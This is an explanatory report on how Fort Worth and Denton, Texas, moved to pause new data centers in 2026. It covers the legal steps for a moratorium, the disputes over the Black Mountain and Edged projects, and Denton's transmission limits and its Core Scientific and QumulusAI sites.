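# Fort Worth's and Denton's Moves to Pause New Data Centers, August to December 2026

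## What did Fort Worth and Denton decide, and what does a pause mean?

In August 2026, the city councils of Fort Worth and Denton, in North Texas, began the process that state law requires before a city may temporarily stop accepting new data centers. Denton's council voted 4-3 to begin on August 4, and Fort Worth's voted unanimously to do so a week later. Neither vote immediately stopped any projects. Denton's council adopted a 90-day pause on December 1. Fort Worth's council has not adopted one, and under the city's schedule it cannot do so before February 2027.

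Such a pause is legally called a moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting, processing or approving applications for one type of development. A Texas council must first pass an initiating resolution, which sets the dates for public hearings but does not itself halt anything. The council can vote on the ordinance that brings the pause into force only after the hearings.

Some coverage of Fort Worth's August 11 meeting treated these two votes as one. Courier Texas' *Fort Worth unanimously passes data center moratorium* and KLIF's *Fort Worth City Council approves 90-day pause on new data center projects* (2026) both announce in their headlines a decision the council had not yet made. Another Courier Texas article, *fort worth residents fight for a data center moratorium*, opens by saying the council voted "to implement" the pause. The correct facts often appeared a few lines later. Courier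 Texas reported in the body of its first article that the pause would begin early the next year, and KLIF's summary says the council was still "considering" one.

KERA News' *Data center moratorium takes first steps* (2026) correctly called the vote the "first move" toward a moratorium. Mayor Mattie Parker described it as the first step that state law requires, according to *Fort Worth Moves Toward Data Center Moratorium*, an article by the think tank Texas Policy Research. The matter was still open three months later, when Castillo and Freemon (2026) wrote on November 10 in *Fort Worth leaders receive data center recommendations that could lead to moratorium* that the city's leaders "could" impose a pause.

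If Fort Worth's council holds its final vote on February 23, 2027, the latest date on the city's schedule, 196 days will have passed since its first vote, more than twice the length of the pause. The city continues to take applications during that time. Caleb Roberts, who directs the environmental group Downwinders at Risk, told KERA News he feared that developers would use the interval to push projects through. The pause also might not pass, because the final vote needs three-fourths of the council.

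### What a data center is, and why new ones are so large

A data center is a building or campus of servers and networking equipment that stores and processes data, along with the power and cooling the machines need. In *Data Center Development Regulations*, a June 2 presentation to Fort Worth's council, Assistant City Manager Jesica McEachern (2026) explained data centers through everyday uses such as searching the internet, sending an email or streaming a video.

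Fort Worth's first data center opened in 2000. The City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers* page now lists four developments, with ten buildings and more than 3 million square feet in total. One more is under construction inside the city limits. Developers have proposed another four there and two in the city's extraterritorial jurisdiction, the area just outside the limits where a Texas city has only some of its usual powers.

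The kind of computing has changed. Training an AI model uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks, and answering the public's questions uses many more around the clock. These chips draw far more power than ordinary office servers. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so more computing requires more cooling equipment. Chips that work on the same model also have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier when they are close together, so developers often prefer one enormous site to several modest ones.

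Power, the rate at which a site uses electricity, is therefore a better guide to the demands a new data center will place on a city than floor area, which is a poor one. It is measured in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts, enough to run a thousand one-kilowatt space heaters at once. A data center's megawatt figure is usually the most it may draw at any moment, and a site that runs day and night stays near that maximum much of the time.

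Denton's two approved data centers differ widely in size. KERA News' *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council weighs stricter development rules* (2026) lists Core Scientific's AI data center at up to 391 MW and QumulusAI's modular one at up to 20 MW. At full capacity, even the smaller one would count as large in Savannah, Georgia, where the City of Savannah's *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) sets the threshold at 10 MW. Core Scientific's maximum is about 39 times that threshold.

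When Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers on August 3, he said that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid serving most of the state, was considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts (474,000 MW) of power. That is over five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and equal to the demand of about 1,200 sites the size of Core Scientific's. Abbott's office attributed about 90 percent of the new requests to data centers. But a request does not guarantee that a site will be built, and nobody knows how many of these sites will exist in ten years.

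### What a pause halts

On its council agenda for August 18, the City of Denton (2026) listed a resolution on a moratorium covering "the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications" for data centers. City staff would not take in new applications, review them, or grant permission. In Fort Worth, the halt would cover decisions on permits and on rezoning land for data centers, KERA News reported from city documents.

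A pause does not apply to existing data centers or to projects that are far enough along. The City of Fort Worth exempts approved projects, projects whose developers have already submitted zoning applications, and vested projects, which have gone far enough in the permit process to stay under the rules in force when they applied. Whether the pause applies to the four sites proposed inside Fort Worth may depend largely on what their developers have filed by February. Focal News' *Denton City Council Approves 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that Denton's pause does not affect Core Scientific or QumulusAI.

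According to the Fort Worth page, state law also says that a moratorium may not prohibit a lawful land use and that the city must adopt development regulations by the time it ends. The pause is meant to give the city time to write those rules. It lasts 90 days and can be extended once for another 90.

Denton's August agenda item covered only land within the city's corporate limits. According to a KERA report quoted by the newsletter Isom's Morning Coffee (2026), in *IMC NORTH TEXAS REPORT, 12-3-26*, the pause that the council adopted in December also covers the territory where Denton holds the state certificates to provide water and sewer service, and the service area of the city's electric utility. A site just outside the city may therefore fall under the pause if it would depend on Denton for power or water.

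### Who controls what

A large data center in Texas needs permissions from both a city and the state, and they decide different things. The City of Fort Worth describes its own authority as limited to four areas:

- **Zoning:** where a data center may stand, how tall it may be and how far it must keep from homes.
- **Noise:** how loud it may be, and when the operator may test its generators.
- **Water service:** the conditions on which the city's own utility will supply the site.
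- **Local incentives:** whether the city forgoes part of a company's taxes, or pays it a grant, to attract the project.

McEachern's June presentation of draft rules had a part for each of the four. But Fort Worth has not fully used these powers. It has no zoning standards specifically for data centers, which follow the general rules for industrial development, and it exempts industrial districts from its maximum sound levels. The city could fill those gaps during a pause.

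State agencies hold the other powers over data centers. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), which regulates the electricity industry, and ERCOT, which the PUC oversees, control access to the grid. Before a large user can draw power, it must go through interconnection, which involves a study of whether the grid can carry the new load, followed by approval to connect. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues air permits, which matter because data centers keep diesel or gas generators for outages and some run engines or turbines for regular power. The Texas Water Development Board plans the statewide water supply. The Comptroller of Public Accounts, the state's chief tax official, has the main responsibility for state tax exemptions.

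Because of this division, a city council cannot address several common complaints about data centers. Fort Worth's council can require a developer to build a sound wall, but it cannot refuse a project a grid connection because the region is short of power, or set emission limits for the generators. Nor may a city use a moratorium to regulate matters outside its authority. The same limits applied to the Fort Worth Data Center & Infrastructure Commission (DCIC), the advisory body that the council created on August 11, and all 19 of its recommendations concern things the city can do itself.

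Fort Worth lacks the state's powers, but it relies on them by requiring data center applicants to prove that the PUC and ERCOT have approved their projects. The preamble to City of Fort Worth's *Ordinance Amending Ch. 14 Data Centers* (2026) cites Abbott's order that the two bodies finish their audit before any data center project moves forward. Unlike the moratorium, the requirement took effect at once, for applications that arrived after the August 11 meeting. It does not stop applicants who already have state approval, and McEachern told KERA News that it does not apply to sites outside the city limits, even those that buy Fort Worth's water.

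The two cities differ most on electricity. Denton owns its utility, Denton Municipal Electric (DME), while Fort Worth's poles and wires belong to Oncor, a private company that answers to the PUC rather than the council. So when Denton's council discussed a pause on August 4, it could question DME's general manager, Antonio Puente, as a member of its own staff. He told the council that the system probably couldn't carry any new project above 75 MW. Charlie Rosendahl, the city's director of development services, added that the transmission system was "already running at or near our capacity," according to KERA News.

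Fort Worth has no such numbers of its own to present at a hearing. This matters because Texas law allows a moratorium for a shortage of essential public facilities, among other grounds, and Denton's council cited a shortage of electricity as one of its reasons for adopting a pause. Denton owns DME, but the utility is part of the ERCOT grid and, as Focal News reported, has had to propose its transmission improvements to ERCOT. Owning DME also gives Denton a financial interest that Fort Worth lacks, because Denton sells power to the companies it regulates.

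### The dates

Fort Worth's schedule has changed since August, and the city has not fully updated its *Data Centers* page. The August schedule put the second public hearing on January 5 and the final vote on February 16. In late October, the page still listed only February 16 for the vote. By mid-November, it had a new list of next steps, with the hearing on January 12 and the vote on February 23, but the answers to common questions lower down still had February 16. February 23 is very probably the current date, because it appears only in the newer version of the page and the city has changed the end of the pause to match. The new list has the pause ending on May 24, 90 days after February 23, instead of May 17 as in the August schedule. The city calls all of these dates tentative.

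Denton's dates come from several sources. KERA News' *Denton community members invited to unite against AI data centers* (2026) places the first proposal in June, and McPhate's *Denton holds first hearing on a data center moratorium* (2026) covers the September hearing. The October date is the one city staff planned in August.

| Date | Fort Worth | Denton |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Staff present draft data center rules (June 2) | Mayor Pro Tem Nick Stevens proposes discussing a moratorium |
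| July 8 | Zoning commission rejects the draft zoning rules, 7-4 | |
| August 4 | | Council directs staff to proceed, 4-3 |
| August 11 | Council starts the moratorium process, unanimously | |
| August 18 | | Resolution with the hearing schedule on the council's agenda |
| September 22 | | First public hearing |
| October 27 | | Planned date of second public hearing |
| November 10 | DCIC report; first public hearing | |
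| December 1 | | Council adopts a 90-day pause, 6-0 |
| January 12, 2027 | Second public hearing and first reading (tentative) | |
| February 23 | Final vote; pause starts if adopted (tentative) | |
| March | | First 90 days end; council may extend after a hearing |
| May 18–24 | Vote on any extension (May 18); first 90 days end (May 24) | |
| End of May | | Pause ends, if extended |
| August 22 | Pause ends, if adopted and extended | |

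Pearce (2026), in *Denton unanimously votes to pause new data center developments*, and FOX 4's *Denton passes 90-day moratorium on new data center developments* (2026) both reported that Denton's council had adopted a pause. In early December 2026, Denton is not accepting applications for new data centers. Developers can still apply in Fort Worth if they have proof of state approval for the grid connection.

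## What led Fort Worth to start a moratorium?

Council member Michael Crain said in May 2026 that Meta's $1.5 billion facility in the north of Fort Worth had operated for more than a decade without complaints, according to KERA News' *As Fort Worth prepares to hold ‘robust’ discussions on growing data centers* (2026). The newer projects are in districts that have no finished data center yet. McEachern showed the council in June that three of the four existing developments are in Council District 10 and the other is in District 5. The four proposed inside the city limits are in Districts 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the one under construction is also in District 7.

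Two of the proposals led to long public disputes: Black Mountain's campus in the southeast and Edged Data Centers' in the far west.

### Black Mountain and its neighbors

Black Mountain, a Fort Worth energy company, wants to build a data center campus worth about $10 billion between the suburbs of Forest Hill, Kennedale and Everman. It assembled the land in pieces and asked the city council to rezone them one after another. The council unanimously approved a 142-acre piece, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported, and had rezoned more than 300 acres by September 2025.

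On September 30, 2025, the company asked the council to rezone another 119 acres, close to Weston Gardens, a plant nursery and historic botanical garden that also hosts events. The owner, Sue Weston, told the council that the buildings' size, noise and light would hurt her event business and disturb the gardens. According to The Dallas Express, her son Jackson said the city would have other chances at a data center but would never get another Weston Gardens, and the council approved the rezoning unanimously.

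Chris Nettles, who represents the area, made the motion to approve. He pointed out that the council had already rezoned the other 300 acres, and he expected a floodplain and woods to shield the gardens from the sight and noise of the data center. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *City Council approves zoning for data center in southeast Fort Worth* (2025), he said afterwards that the jobs and tax revenue outweighed the drawbacks. His first argument shows how rezoning in pieces can help a developer, because each approval becomes a reason for the next. Nine months later, Nettles signed the call for a moratorium.

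The council was more cautious about Black Mountain's next request. In February 2026 it put off a decision on 80 more acres because members wanted more details about the site plan and wanted to know why the company needed the land. Leaders in Forest Hill and Everman had also raised concerns. After several postponements, the request is due back before the council on December 8.

The site plan, which lays out the buildings on the 187 acres meant for the data center itself, was a separate item. The Zoning Commission, which advises the council on land use, unanimously recommended it on April 8, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The council was due to vote on May 12 but tabled the item less than three hours before the meeting, the Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth tables $10B data center site plan vote* reported. The vote was rescheduled for June 23, then postponed again. Nettles told the paper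 that the vote would take place in August, after the council had acted on general rules for data centers, according to *Fort Worth pushes vote to August for $10B data center site plan*.

By then the opponents had organized. Weston and Letitia Wilbourn, a resident of the Echo Heights neighborhood, helped lead a group called DFW Communities Over Data Centers. Wilbourn's objection, unlike Weston's, was that industry kept arriving in the mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhoods of southeast Fort Worth. She also complained to KERA News that the city had rules for residents but none for data centers.

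### The tax break for Edged

Edged planned a smaller project, worth about $1.1 billion, on 186 acres near the Veale Ranch development in Crain's District 3. The land already had industrial zoning. The company wanted a tax abatement from the council, an agreement in which a city gives up part of a company's property tax for a set number of years. When residents of southwest Fort Worth and neighboring Benbrook learned of it in March 2026, they formed the 2871 Community Coalition, named for a nearby road.

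Hundreds of people came to a meeting with Edged on March 24. They asked for regular outside studies of noise, power use and water consumption, and company representatives said the company either already did such studies or did not have to, according to KERA News' *‘Enough concern today’* (2026).

The council took up the abatement a week later, on March 31. Crain was ready to approve it with conditions, including noise limits, compliance reports and a public website about the project. He withdrew his motion after more than 90 minutes of public comment, according to CBS News' *Community pushback pauses Fort Worth vote on tax break*. The council then voted unanimously to delay the decision. Mayor Mattie Parker said the vote would probably move to May 12.

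Both the developer and its opponents thought the tax abatement agreement would let the city require more of Edged than its ordinary rules did. Taylor Baird of PMB Capital, the developer of Veale Ranch, argued that officials could use the agreement to enforce standards stricter than city ordinances, according to The Real Deal's *Fort Worth delays tax incentives for $1B-plus data center after resident pushback*. Brenna Sestak, a Benbrook resident, told the council that residents could get written protections only through such an agreement. She wanted the city to fix that by tightening its rules for all data centers.

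Edged withdrew its application for a tax break on April 30, so Crain's conditions no longer applied. The city's economic development director said in a notice that the withdrawal applied only to the tax break, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Proposed Veale Ranch data center withdraws request for Fort Worth tax break*. Crain asked whether the project had ever needed one. The site already had its zoning and the company no longer wanted a subsidy, so the council had little left to bargain with. To hold Edged to stricter standards, it would probably have to write them into the city's general rules.

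The city had already begun work on those rules. On March 23, Crain asked City Manager Jay Chapa for a report on how the city evaluates data centers. The staff presented the report, along with draft regulations, on June 2.

### Why the Zoning Commission voted no

The zoning part of the staff's package would have banned cryptocurrency mining and required 250 feet between a data center and the nearest homes. Staff planned to take that part to the Zoning Commission on July 8 and the whole package to the council on August 11, ten weeks after the first presentation.

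The city held an open house on June 30 and ran a survey that had drawn more than 900 responses by the commission's meeting. The commissioners had to vote a week before the survey closed on July 15. McEachern told them that residents' greatest concern was distance from homes.

More than 20 people spoke at the July 8 meeting. The commission usually gives opponents of an item seven minutes in total, but this time it set no limit, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth Zoning Commission votes against data center restrictions*. Lydia Faith, of the group Tarrant4Change, asked the commissioners to allow data centers only in heavy industrial zones. Ambika Sharma, of the group 817 Gather, wanted at least a mile between data centers and homes or hospitals and asked for a moratorium.

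The commission voted 7-4 to recommend that the council reject the draft, although the City of Fort Worth records that the commission supported stronger regulations and could not agree on amendments. All the commissioners thought the draft needed changes, including to the 250-foot distance and to the list of industrial zones that would allow data centers. Their failure to agree on amendments explains much of the vote, because a yes vote would have recommended the draft as it stood.

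Some commissioners also thought the draft was unfinished. Matt McCoy called it "insufficient at this time," according to KERA News' *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules* (2026), and said it was hard to vote on something with so many variables. Charles Edmonds wanted the city to focus on larger data centers and to study how noise varies with size. The ban on cryptocurrency mining also caused confusion because the ordinance's text did not match the staff's presentation. McEachern and a city attorney had to explain that the ban was meant to be complete.

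The other complaint was that the commission had too little time. Jacob Wurman said it had spent four months on amendments for the Stockyards, the city's historic cattle-market district, and that he felt "a little bit under the gun." The commissioners considered postponing the item before they voted it down. Their vote was only a recommendation, so the council could still have adopted the draft in August.

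### The July 9 letter

The next day, council members Elizabeth Beck, Carlos Flores, Mia Hall, Jeanette Martinez and Chris Nettles said they would propose a moratorium when the council returned from its summer break. In their letter, they cited data centers' effects on the environment, the power grid and neighborhood noise, but acknowledged the industry's growing importance to the economy, according to The Real Deal's *Fort Worth City Council members call for data center development moratorium* (2026).

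The proposal had five signatures, one short of a majority on the eleven-member council. KERA News' *Majority of Fort Worth council members call for data center moratorium* reported that Crain confirmed his support after the announcement, becoming the sixth supporter. The signers had not asked him, Parker, Chris Jamieson, Macy Hill or Charlie Lauersdorf to join them. Deborah Peoples endorsed the proposal on social media the same afternoon. Seven supporters were enough to start the process, but the final vote requires three-fourths of the council, or nine members.

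Crain was open to a "short" moratorium if it gave the city the time it needed. He worried that the state might limit local control if Fort Worth failed to write its own rules. Beck, a lawyer, acknowledged that developers might sue over a moratorium and said she would take that risk.

Parker objected to the timing. At that point the council could not have adopted a moratorium before December, and she was concerned that the process would leave Fort Worth without stricter rules for at least five months, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth to consider starting lengthy data center moratorium process* (2026). City staff also said they could update the rules faster than the council could adopt a moratorium.

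Beck replied that regulation was the goal and that the city would work on it during the moratorium. She wanted the rules "right over rushed," with more time for experts and the public, and she wanted to follow the process the city had used to develop its gas well drilling ordinance. Fort Worth sits on the Barnett Shale, a gas field that companies drilled heavily in the 2000s, and drilling there had raised similar questions about noise and distance from homes. Peter Irvin, a resident, had called data centers "the oil and gas of this decade" at the Edged meeting in March.

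Parker's warning has mostly proved correct. On the current schedule, a pause would start seven and a half months after the letter, and the city has adopted neither the zoning standards nor the noise limits that staff proposed in June. Beck's argument also has some support, because in July the city was considering a draft that its own Zoning Commission had just called too weak.

Within days, the city was no longer advancing the moratorium and the rules together. Mantas reported in *Fort Worth pulls major data center regulations from agenda* that by July 13, Chapa had taken the zoning, noise and incentive items off the August 11 agenda, leaving only the water rules. Sharma urged the council to call a special meeting to start the moratorium process before August, but the council did not start it until August 11. At the end of July, Martinez proposed the advisory commission that became the DCIC.

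### The August 11 meeting

Residents packed the council chamber on August 11 and testified for hours. Most speakers wanted the moratorium, though many were unhappy with how the city had handled it. Kent DeCardenas said the council should have begun studying a pause months earlier, KERA News reported. Gary Hogan, who opposes the Edged project, doubted that any council member would want to live 200 feet from a data center. State Representative Vikki Goodwin, an Austin Democrat running for lieutenant governor, said a moratorium would send a signal to state lawmakers.

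Sue Weston said that on the night the council members rezoned the land beside her gardens, they promised to find a way to protect the property. "I am going to hold you to that," she told them. Beck told the audience that the council was not their enemy.

The council then took these decisions:

| Item | Vote |
|---|---|
| Resolution to start the moratorium process | Unanimous |
| Creation of the DCIC | 10-1, Macy Hill against |
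| Appointment of Michael Slattery as DCIC chairman | 10-0, Hill recused |
| Rule that applicants show state grid approval | 10-1 |
| New water and wastewater criteria | Adopted |

News reports differ on the vote to create the commission. FOX 4's *Fort Worth City Council takes initial steps toward 90-day pause* described a unanimous vote that both created the committee and advanced the moratorium. KERA News and Courier Texas separately reported 10-1 votes on the commission and on the application rule, and KERA News' *Newly formed commission set to advise Fort Worth on data center regulations* (2026) named Hill as the only vote against the commission. The 10-1 count is more credible because FOX 4 combined two votes in one sentence, and only the moratorium vote was unanimous.

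Hill's reason for voting against creating the commission is less clear, and KERA News did not report one. She recused herself from Slattery's appointment because he teaches at Texas Christian University, where she is a trustee, but that conflict does not explain her vote against the commission itself. Neither KERA News nor Courier Texas named the member who opposed the application rule, so it is uncertain whether Hill cast both dissenting votes.

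Hill and Parker both voted for the initiating resolution. The August schedule that came with it had the pause beginning on February 16, later than anyone had suggested earlier in the summer. McEachern had told the council in June that a pause could begin in late October, and in July the expected date was December. Part of the change came from starting the process later, but the city also set the first hearing for November 10, three months after the vote and a week after the DCIC's report was due. Waiting for the commission's advice therefore gave developers more time to apply.

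Nearly 50 speakers addressed the proposed commission. They supported it but wanted all its members to live in Fort Worth, and some wanted academics and industry experts to advise without a vote. The council raised the number of community representatives from three to five and asked that experts live in the city "where feasible." Beck said she did not want to exclude good experts who lived elsewhere. The commission had less than three months to report, which Lauren Ivy Chiong told Courier Texas was far too little time.

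Slattery, who directs TCU's Institute for Environmental Studies, chose eleven voting members and did not vote himself. The members included two of the moratorium's most active supporters, Sharma and Krista Erbe of the 2871 Community Coalition. They also included an executive of the data center company QTS and a member of the local Sierra Club's executive committee. The council's rules had called for someone from a local electricity provider and someone from the Tarrant Regional Water District, which supplies the city's raw water, but the membership list on the city's website shows no one with either affiliation.

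Under the application rule, developers must show state approvals as early as the predevelopment conference, a preliminary meeting with city staff. Lauersdorf and Martinez had asked for something similar in March, when they urged the city to seek ERCOT's approval of data centers before construction. A developer without state approval therefore cannot get past the early stages in Fort Worth, even though the moratorium has not begun. This partly addresses Parker's concern about the months of waiting and Caleb Roberts's fear that developers would rush in.

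The rule exempts data centers whose owners ask the city to annex the site. The city does not explain this exemption in the ordinance, but McEachern's June presentation warned that the city loses oversight and revenue when data centers are built just outside its limits, so staff may have wanted to avoid discouraging developers from joining the city. The ordinance's definition of a data center also leaves out cryptocurrency mining. The withdrawn zoning rules would have banned mining operations, but for now they do not have to show grid approval under this rule.

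The water criteria were the only part of the June package that remained. They have no end date, unlike a moratorium, and they require every new data center in the city utility's service area to use closed-loop cooling and get a wastewater permit. The permit lets the city demand chemical disclosures and inspect the site.

### Black Mountain returns to the council

Two weeks later, on August 25, Black Mountain's site plan came back to the council, and many speakers asked it to table the plan until the DCIC had reported. Sharma argued that if the city was going to invest in expert advice, it should wait to hear it.

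The council approved Black Mountain's revised plan, which took up less ground and had four buildings of up to 70 feet, according to CRE Daily's *Fort Worth Data Center Plan From Black Mountain Wins OK*. The council also raised the required setback from the proposed 150 feet to 300 feet, according to Govly's summary of the session, *City Council Day Meeting* (2026). The company already intended to keep its buildings about that far from homes, so the change mainly made that distance binding.

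Rhett Bennett, Black Mountain's chief executive, noted that the site already had zoning for a data center. A refusal would have blocked this layout but left the zoning in place. Still, the approval means a moratorium will not affect this project, which had done as much as any other to create demand for one. The 300-foot setback is larger than the 250 feet staff had proposed in June, but the DCIC recommended 350 feet eleven weeks later, with more for taller buildings.

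The opponents had won a concession on cooling. In September 2025, a Black Mountain spokesperson said it was premature to say what system the company would use, but by May 2026 the company planned to use closed-loop cooling.

### The first hearing

The DCIC held six meetings between September 4 and October 27. Fort Worth Business Press' *Data center commission delivers recommendations to City Council* (2026) reported that it delivered its final report at a special work session on November 10. This was a week later than the council had first asked. The City of Fort Worth had scheduled the session for 4 p.m. and the first public hearing on the moratorium for the 6 p.m. council meeting, which left two hours between them instead of the week in the original timetable.

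The report changed no rules, since the council must act separately on each recommendation. Fort Worth Weekly's *Data Center Moratorium?* (2026) took up the subject the next day, beginning with a walk through Weston Gardens.

Black Mountain's request for the additional 80 acres is still pending. The council plans to consider it on December 8, before the second hearing on the moratorium. A later vote would probably make little difference, because the moratorium exempts applications already on file.

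## What led Denton from two approved data centers to a pause?

Both of Denton's approved data centers lease city land and have contracts for power from the city's utility, DME. The council therefore had more control over them than Fort Worth's council had over Black Mountain or Edged, and for years it welcomed them. In 2024 it voted twice on Core Scientific's AI plans, with no votes against. At the second vote, DME told the council that its transmission system could not yet carry the whole project. Two years later, the council cited a shortage of electricity as a reason to pause new data centers.

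### Core Scientific moves from mining to AI

Core Scientific, an Austin company, has operated in Denton since 2021, near the city's gas-fired power plant. It began by mining cryptocurrency, which means running computers on calculations that earn digital coins. A mine can shut down when electricity is expensive and lose only the coins it would have earned in those hours. Bailey (2026) reports in *Denton*, the April edition of the newspaper Community Impact, that the company originally leased 31 acres and had access to 294 MW.

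In August 2024, about six months after leaving bankruptcy, Core Scientific asked to use its two largest buildings, still under construction, for AI. The council agreed 5-0, with two members absent, according to KERA News' *Core Scientific gets approval to bring high-powered computing for AI to Denton*. Terry Naulty, DME's assistant general manager, said the AI computers would run continuously, need air conditioning and have 22 backup generators. Council member Paul Meltzer asked what would happen if the company went bankrupt again. Naulty replied that Core Scientific had paid Denton everything it owed the first time and that DME held enough collateral to protect residents.

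DME spokesperson Stuart Birdseye told KERA News that the utility could not necessarily have refused, because it has to serve a data center in its area like any other customer. If so, the council's best chance to limit demand is to use its control over land when a developer applies to build.

In November 2024 the company gave up mining in Denton altogether. The council unanimously approved a new power agreement and leased the company another 42.9 acres, bringing its total to about 78 acres, according to KERA News' *Goodbye, crypto; hello, AI*. DME officials expected jobs and tax revenue, and Birdseye said a larger customer base would spread the utility's fixed costs. The site's new maximum is 394 MW according to Bailey and 391 MW according to city staff.

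The change also made the site a firm load, which DME has to supply at all hours whatever the price. Council member Brian Beck preferred this, arguing that planned consumption was better than shutting down in a crisis and that the city could now contract for wind and solar power to cover it.

The disadvantage is that Denton would have to cut more power in a grid emergency. When the state runs short of power, ERCOT orders each utility to make a share of the total cut. Puente, DME's general manager, told the council that Denton's share would rise from 0.5 percent to 1 percent. If ERCOT ordered a cut of 10,000 MW, Denton would have to drop 100 MW instead of 50. Core Scientific could lose power too, and DME said it would try to keep hospitals and emergency services running.

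The conversion took longer than planned. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a $635 million project, covering the mining buildings and a new office, due for completion in December 2025. In August 2026 the site was still approaching full buildout.

### QumulusAI's smaller project

The council had approved a lease and power agreement with QumulusAI on August 6, 2024, two weeks before its first vote on Core Scientific's AI plans, according to Community Impact's *Data centers rise in Denton* (2026). The vote in January 2026 was about land use. To build a modular data center on about four acres, QumulusAI needed a specific use permit, which allows a particular use on one site. The City of Denton's (2026) agenda for January 13 shows that the Planning and Zoning Commission had recommended the permit 6-0.

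Accounts of the project's purpose differ. KERA News described QumulusAI as mainly an AI cloud company, whereas Focal News reported that the center was designed for cryptocurrency mining. AI is more likely, since Community Impact also found that the company sells high-performance computing and access to graphics processors. The opening date is even less certain. A July report said both Denton projects would finish in fall 2026, but QumulusAI's website listed 2028, and Focal News still described construction as "imminent" in December.

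Brittany Sotelo, Denton's economic development director, told Bailey that by the spring of 2026 the city was not actively recruiting data centers, though it supported the ones it had.

### Why the power lines are nearly full

*Denton Area Transmission Improvements* (Zimmerer, 2026), a DME presentation to ERCOT's planners, puts the 2024 summer peak of the utility's customers at 409 MW. It lists data centers separately, with 297 MW already online and another 114 MW under signed agreements to connect. The total of 411 MW equals Core Scientific's 391 MW plus QumulusAI's 20 MW.

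At full capacity, two customers could draw as much power as all the others did at the peak of summer, for a total of about 820 MW. The 409 MW peak may include some of Core Scientific's mining, but probably not much, because miners tend to shut down at peak hours. Puente's forecast that Denton's share of emergency cuts would double fits this estimate.

The difference over a whole year would be even larger, because homes and shops use much less power at night and in mild weather. If both data centers ran at their maximum all year, they would use 3.6 million megawatt-hours, twice the annual amount DME was supplying when the council approved Core Scientific's expansion. Their actual use will be somewhat lower, since no site runs at its maximum all the time.

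Denton's immediate problem is transmission, the high-voltage lines and transformers that bring power into the city and move it around. A line heats up as it carries more current, so each one has a limit. If a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. Planners therefore simulate the loss of each important line or transformer and check whether the others would stay within their limits. A system can fail this test even if every line is well below its limit on an ordinary day, which is why Denton's system can be "at or near" capacity without any blackouts.

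DME's simulations showed overloads on several 138-kilovolt lines and on the transformers that connect them to the 345-kilovolt network. ERCOT ran its own tests using forecast demand for the summer of 2031. In July 2026, *Denton Municipal Electric (DME)* (Richardson, 2026) reported four overloads and concluded that the area needed upgrades. Denton's growth is only part of the cause. ERCOT's forecast included 7,889 MW of large new loads in five counties, with 5,401 MW in Dallas County and 362 MW in Denton County.

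Against this background, Puente said in August that a new project above 75 MW was probably beyond the system's present capacity. Ordinary growth will also use some of the remaining capacity. Zimmerer put that growth at 2.65 percent a year, which would add about 70 MW to the 2024 peak by 2030, nearly as much as a 75 MW data center.

Seventy-five megawatts is also the size above which ERCOT must evaluate a project, as Gerard Hudspeth, then the departing mayor, explained in a June column, *Denton's two data center projects* (2026). Core Scientific needed that evaluation and passed it, while QumulusAI was too small to need one. Several 60 MW projects could therefore overload the system without any of them needing an ERCOT evaluation, and DME would have to prevent that. Rosendahl, the development services director, told the council in December that DME had no process for taking in data center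 applications and making sure "we don't overcommit ourselves to future connections," Focal News reported.

### The upgrades keep moving back

When the council approved the expansion in 2024, DME said Core Scientific's final phase could receive power only after the utility had fixed the overloads. Core Scientific agreed to pay for the infrastructure that connects its site, including two new substations there. Any solution for the wider system needed ERCOT's approval, according to Cross Timbers Gazette's *Denton approves $6.1B expansion for digital mining company's AI supercomputer* (2025). The expected completion date has since moved by at least two years:

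| Date of estimate | Work planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Several options under study | 2027–2029 |
| April 2026 | New lines and substations, $222 million | Summer 2030 |
| September 2026 | Transmission projects worth $300 million | 2031 at the earliest |

The September figure may cover more work than the April one, so the $78 million difference is not necessarily a cost overrun.

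The delay may affect Core Scientific itself. The 114 MW not yet connected in April was probably QumulusAI's 20 MW plus the remaining 94 MW of Core Scientific's allowance. Unless DME has found a temporary solution, Core Scientific could finish its buildings years before it can use all 391 MW.

DME's April plan called for about 12 miles of new 345-kilovolt line and about 8 miles of new 138-kilovolt lines. Zimmerer told the planners that DME had compared seven options and that only this one removed every overload. But in an August 18 update, ERCOT reported that DME's plan would still leave two overloads (Richardson, 2026). The only option that left none was to upgrade about 23 miles of existing lines. That would also let the study area carry about 1,058 MW more, although the area is much larger than Denton and DME could not claim all of the extra capacity.

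ERCOT did not yet have a cost for this alternative and hoped to take a recommendation to its board in December. Upgrading existing lines would require no new routes, which might save time. Until the board decides, 2031 is the best available estimate, but the actual date could be earlier or later.

### The residents' campaign and the elections

Residents complained on social media about electric bills and water use after the council approved the two projects. One of the residents, Shaun Treat, told Community Impact that cities accepted data centers for the jobs and tax revenue but had "zero backup plan" if water and energy ran short. He pointed to the grid failure during Winter Storm Uri in 2021.

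Data centers then became an issue in the spring city elections. Chris Watts spoke of a moratorium while campaigning for mayor, and won. Nick Stevens, who won a council seat in May and became mayor pro tem, asked his colleagues in June to discuss one. Focal News dates his request to May, but KERA News, which reported on it only a month afterward, dates it to June. McPhate wrote in September that residents had made their feelings clear "on and off the campaign trail" since January. It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed, but the elections gave the council's two leading posts to people willing to consider a pause.

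Hudspeth defended the two projects in his last column as mayor. He wrote that ERCOT had approved the larger one, that both companies would pay the full cost of their power and its delivery, and that filling and testing their systems would take less than 1 percent of the water the city treats in a year. The ERCOT approval applied to a project the city had already accepted and did not settle whether there was room for another.

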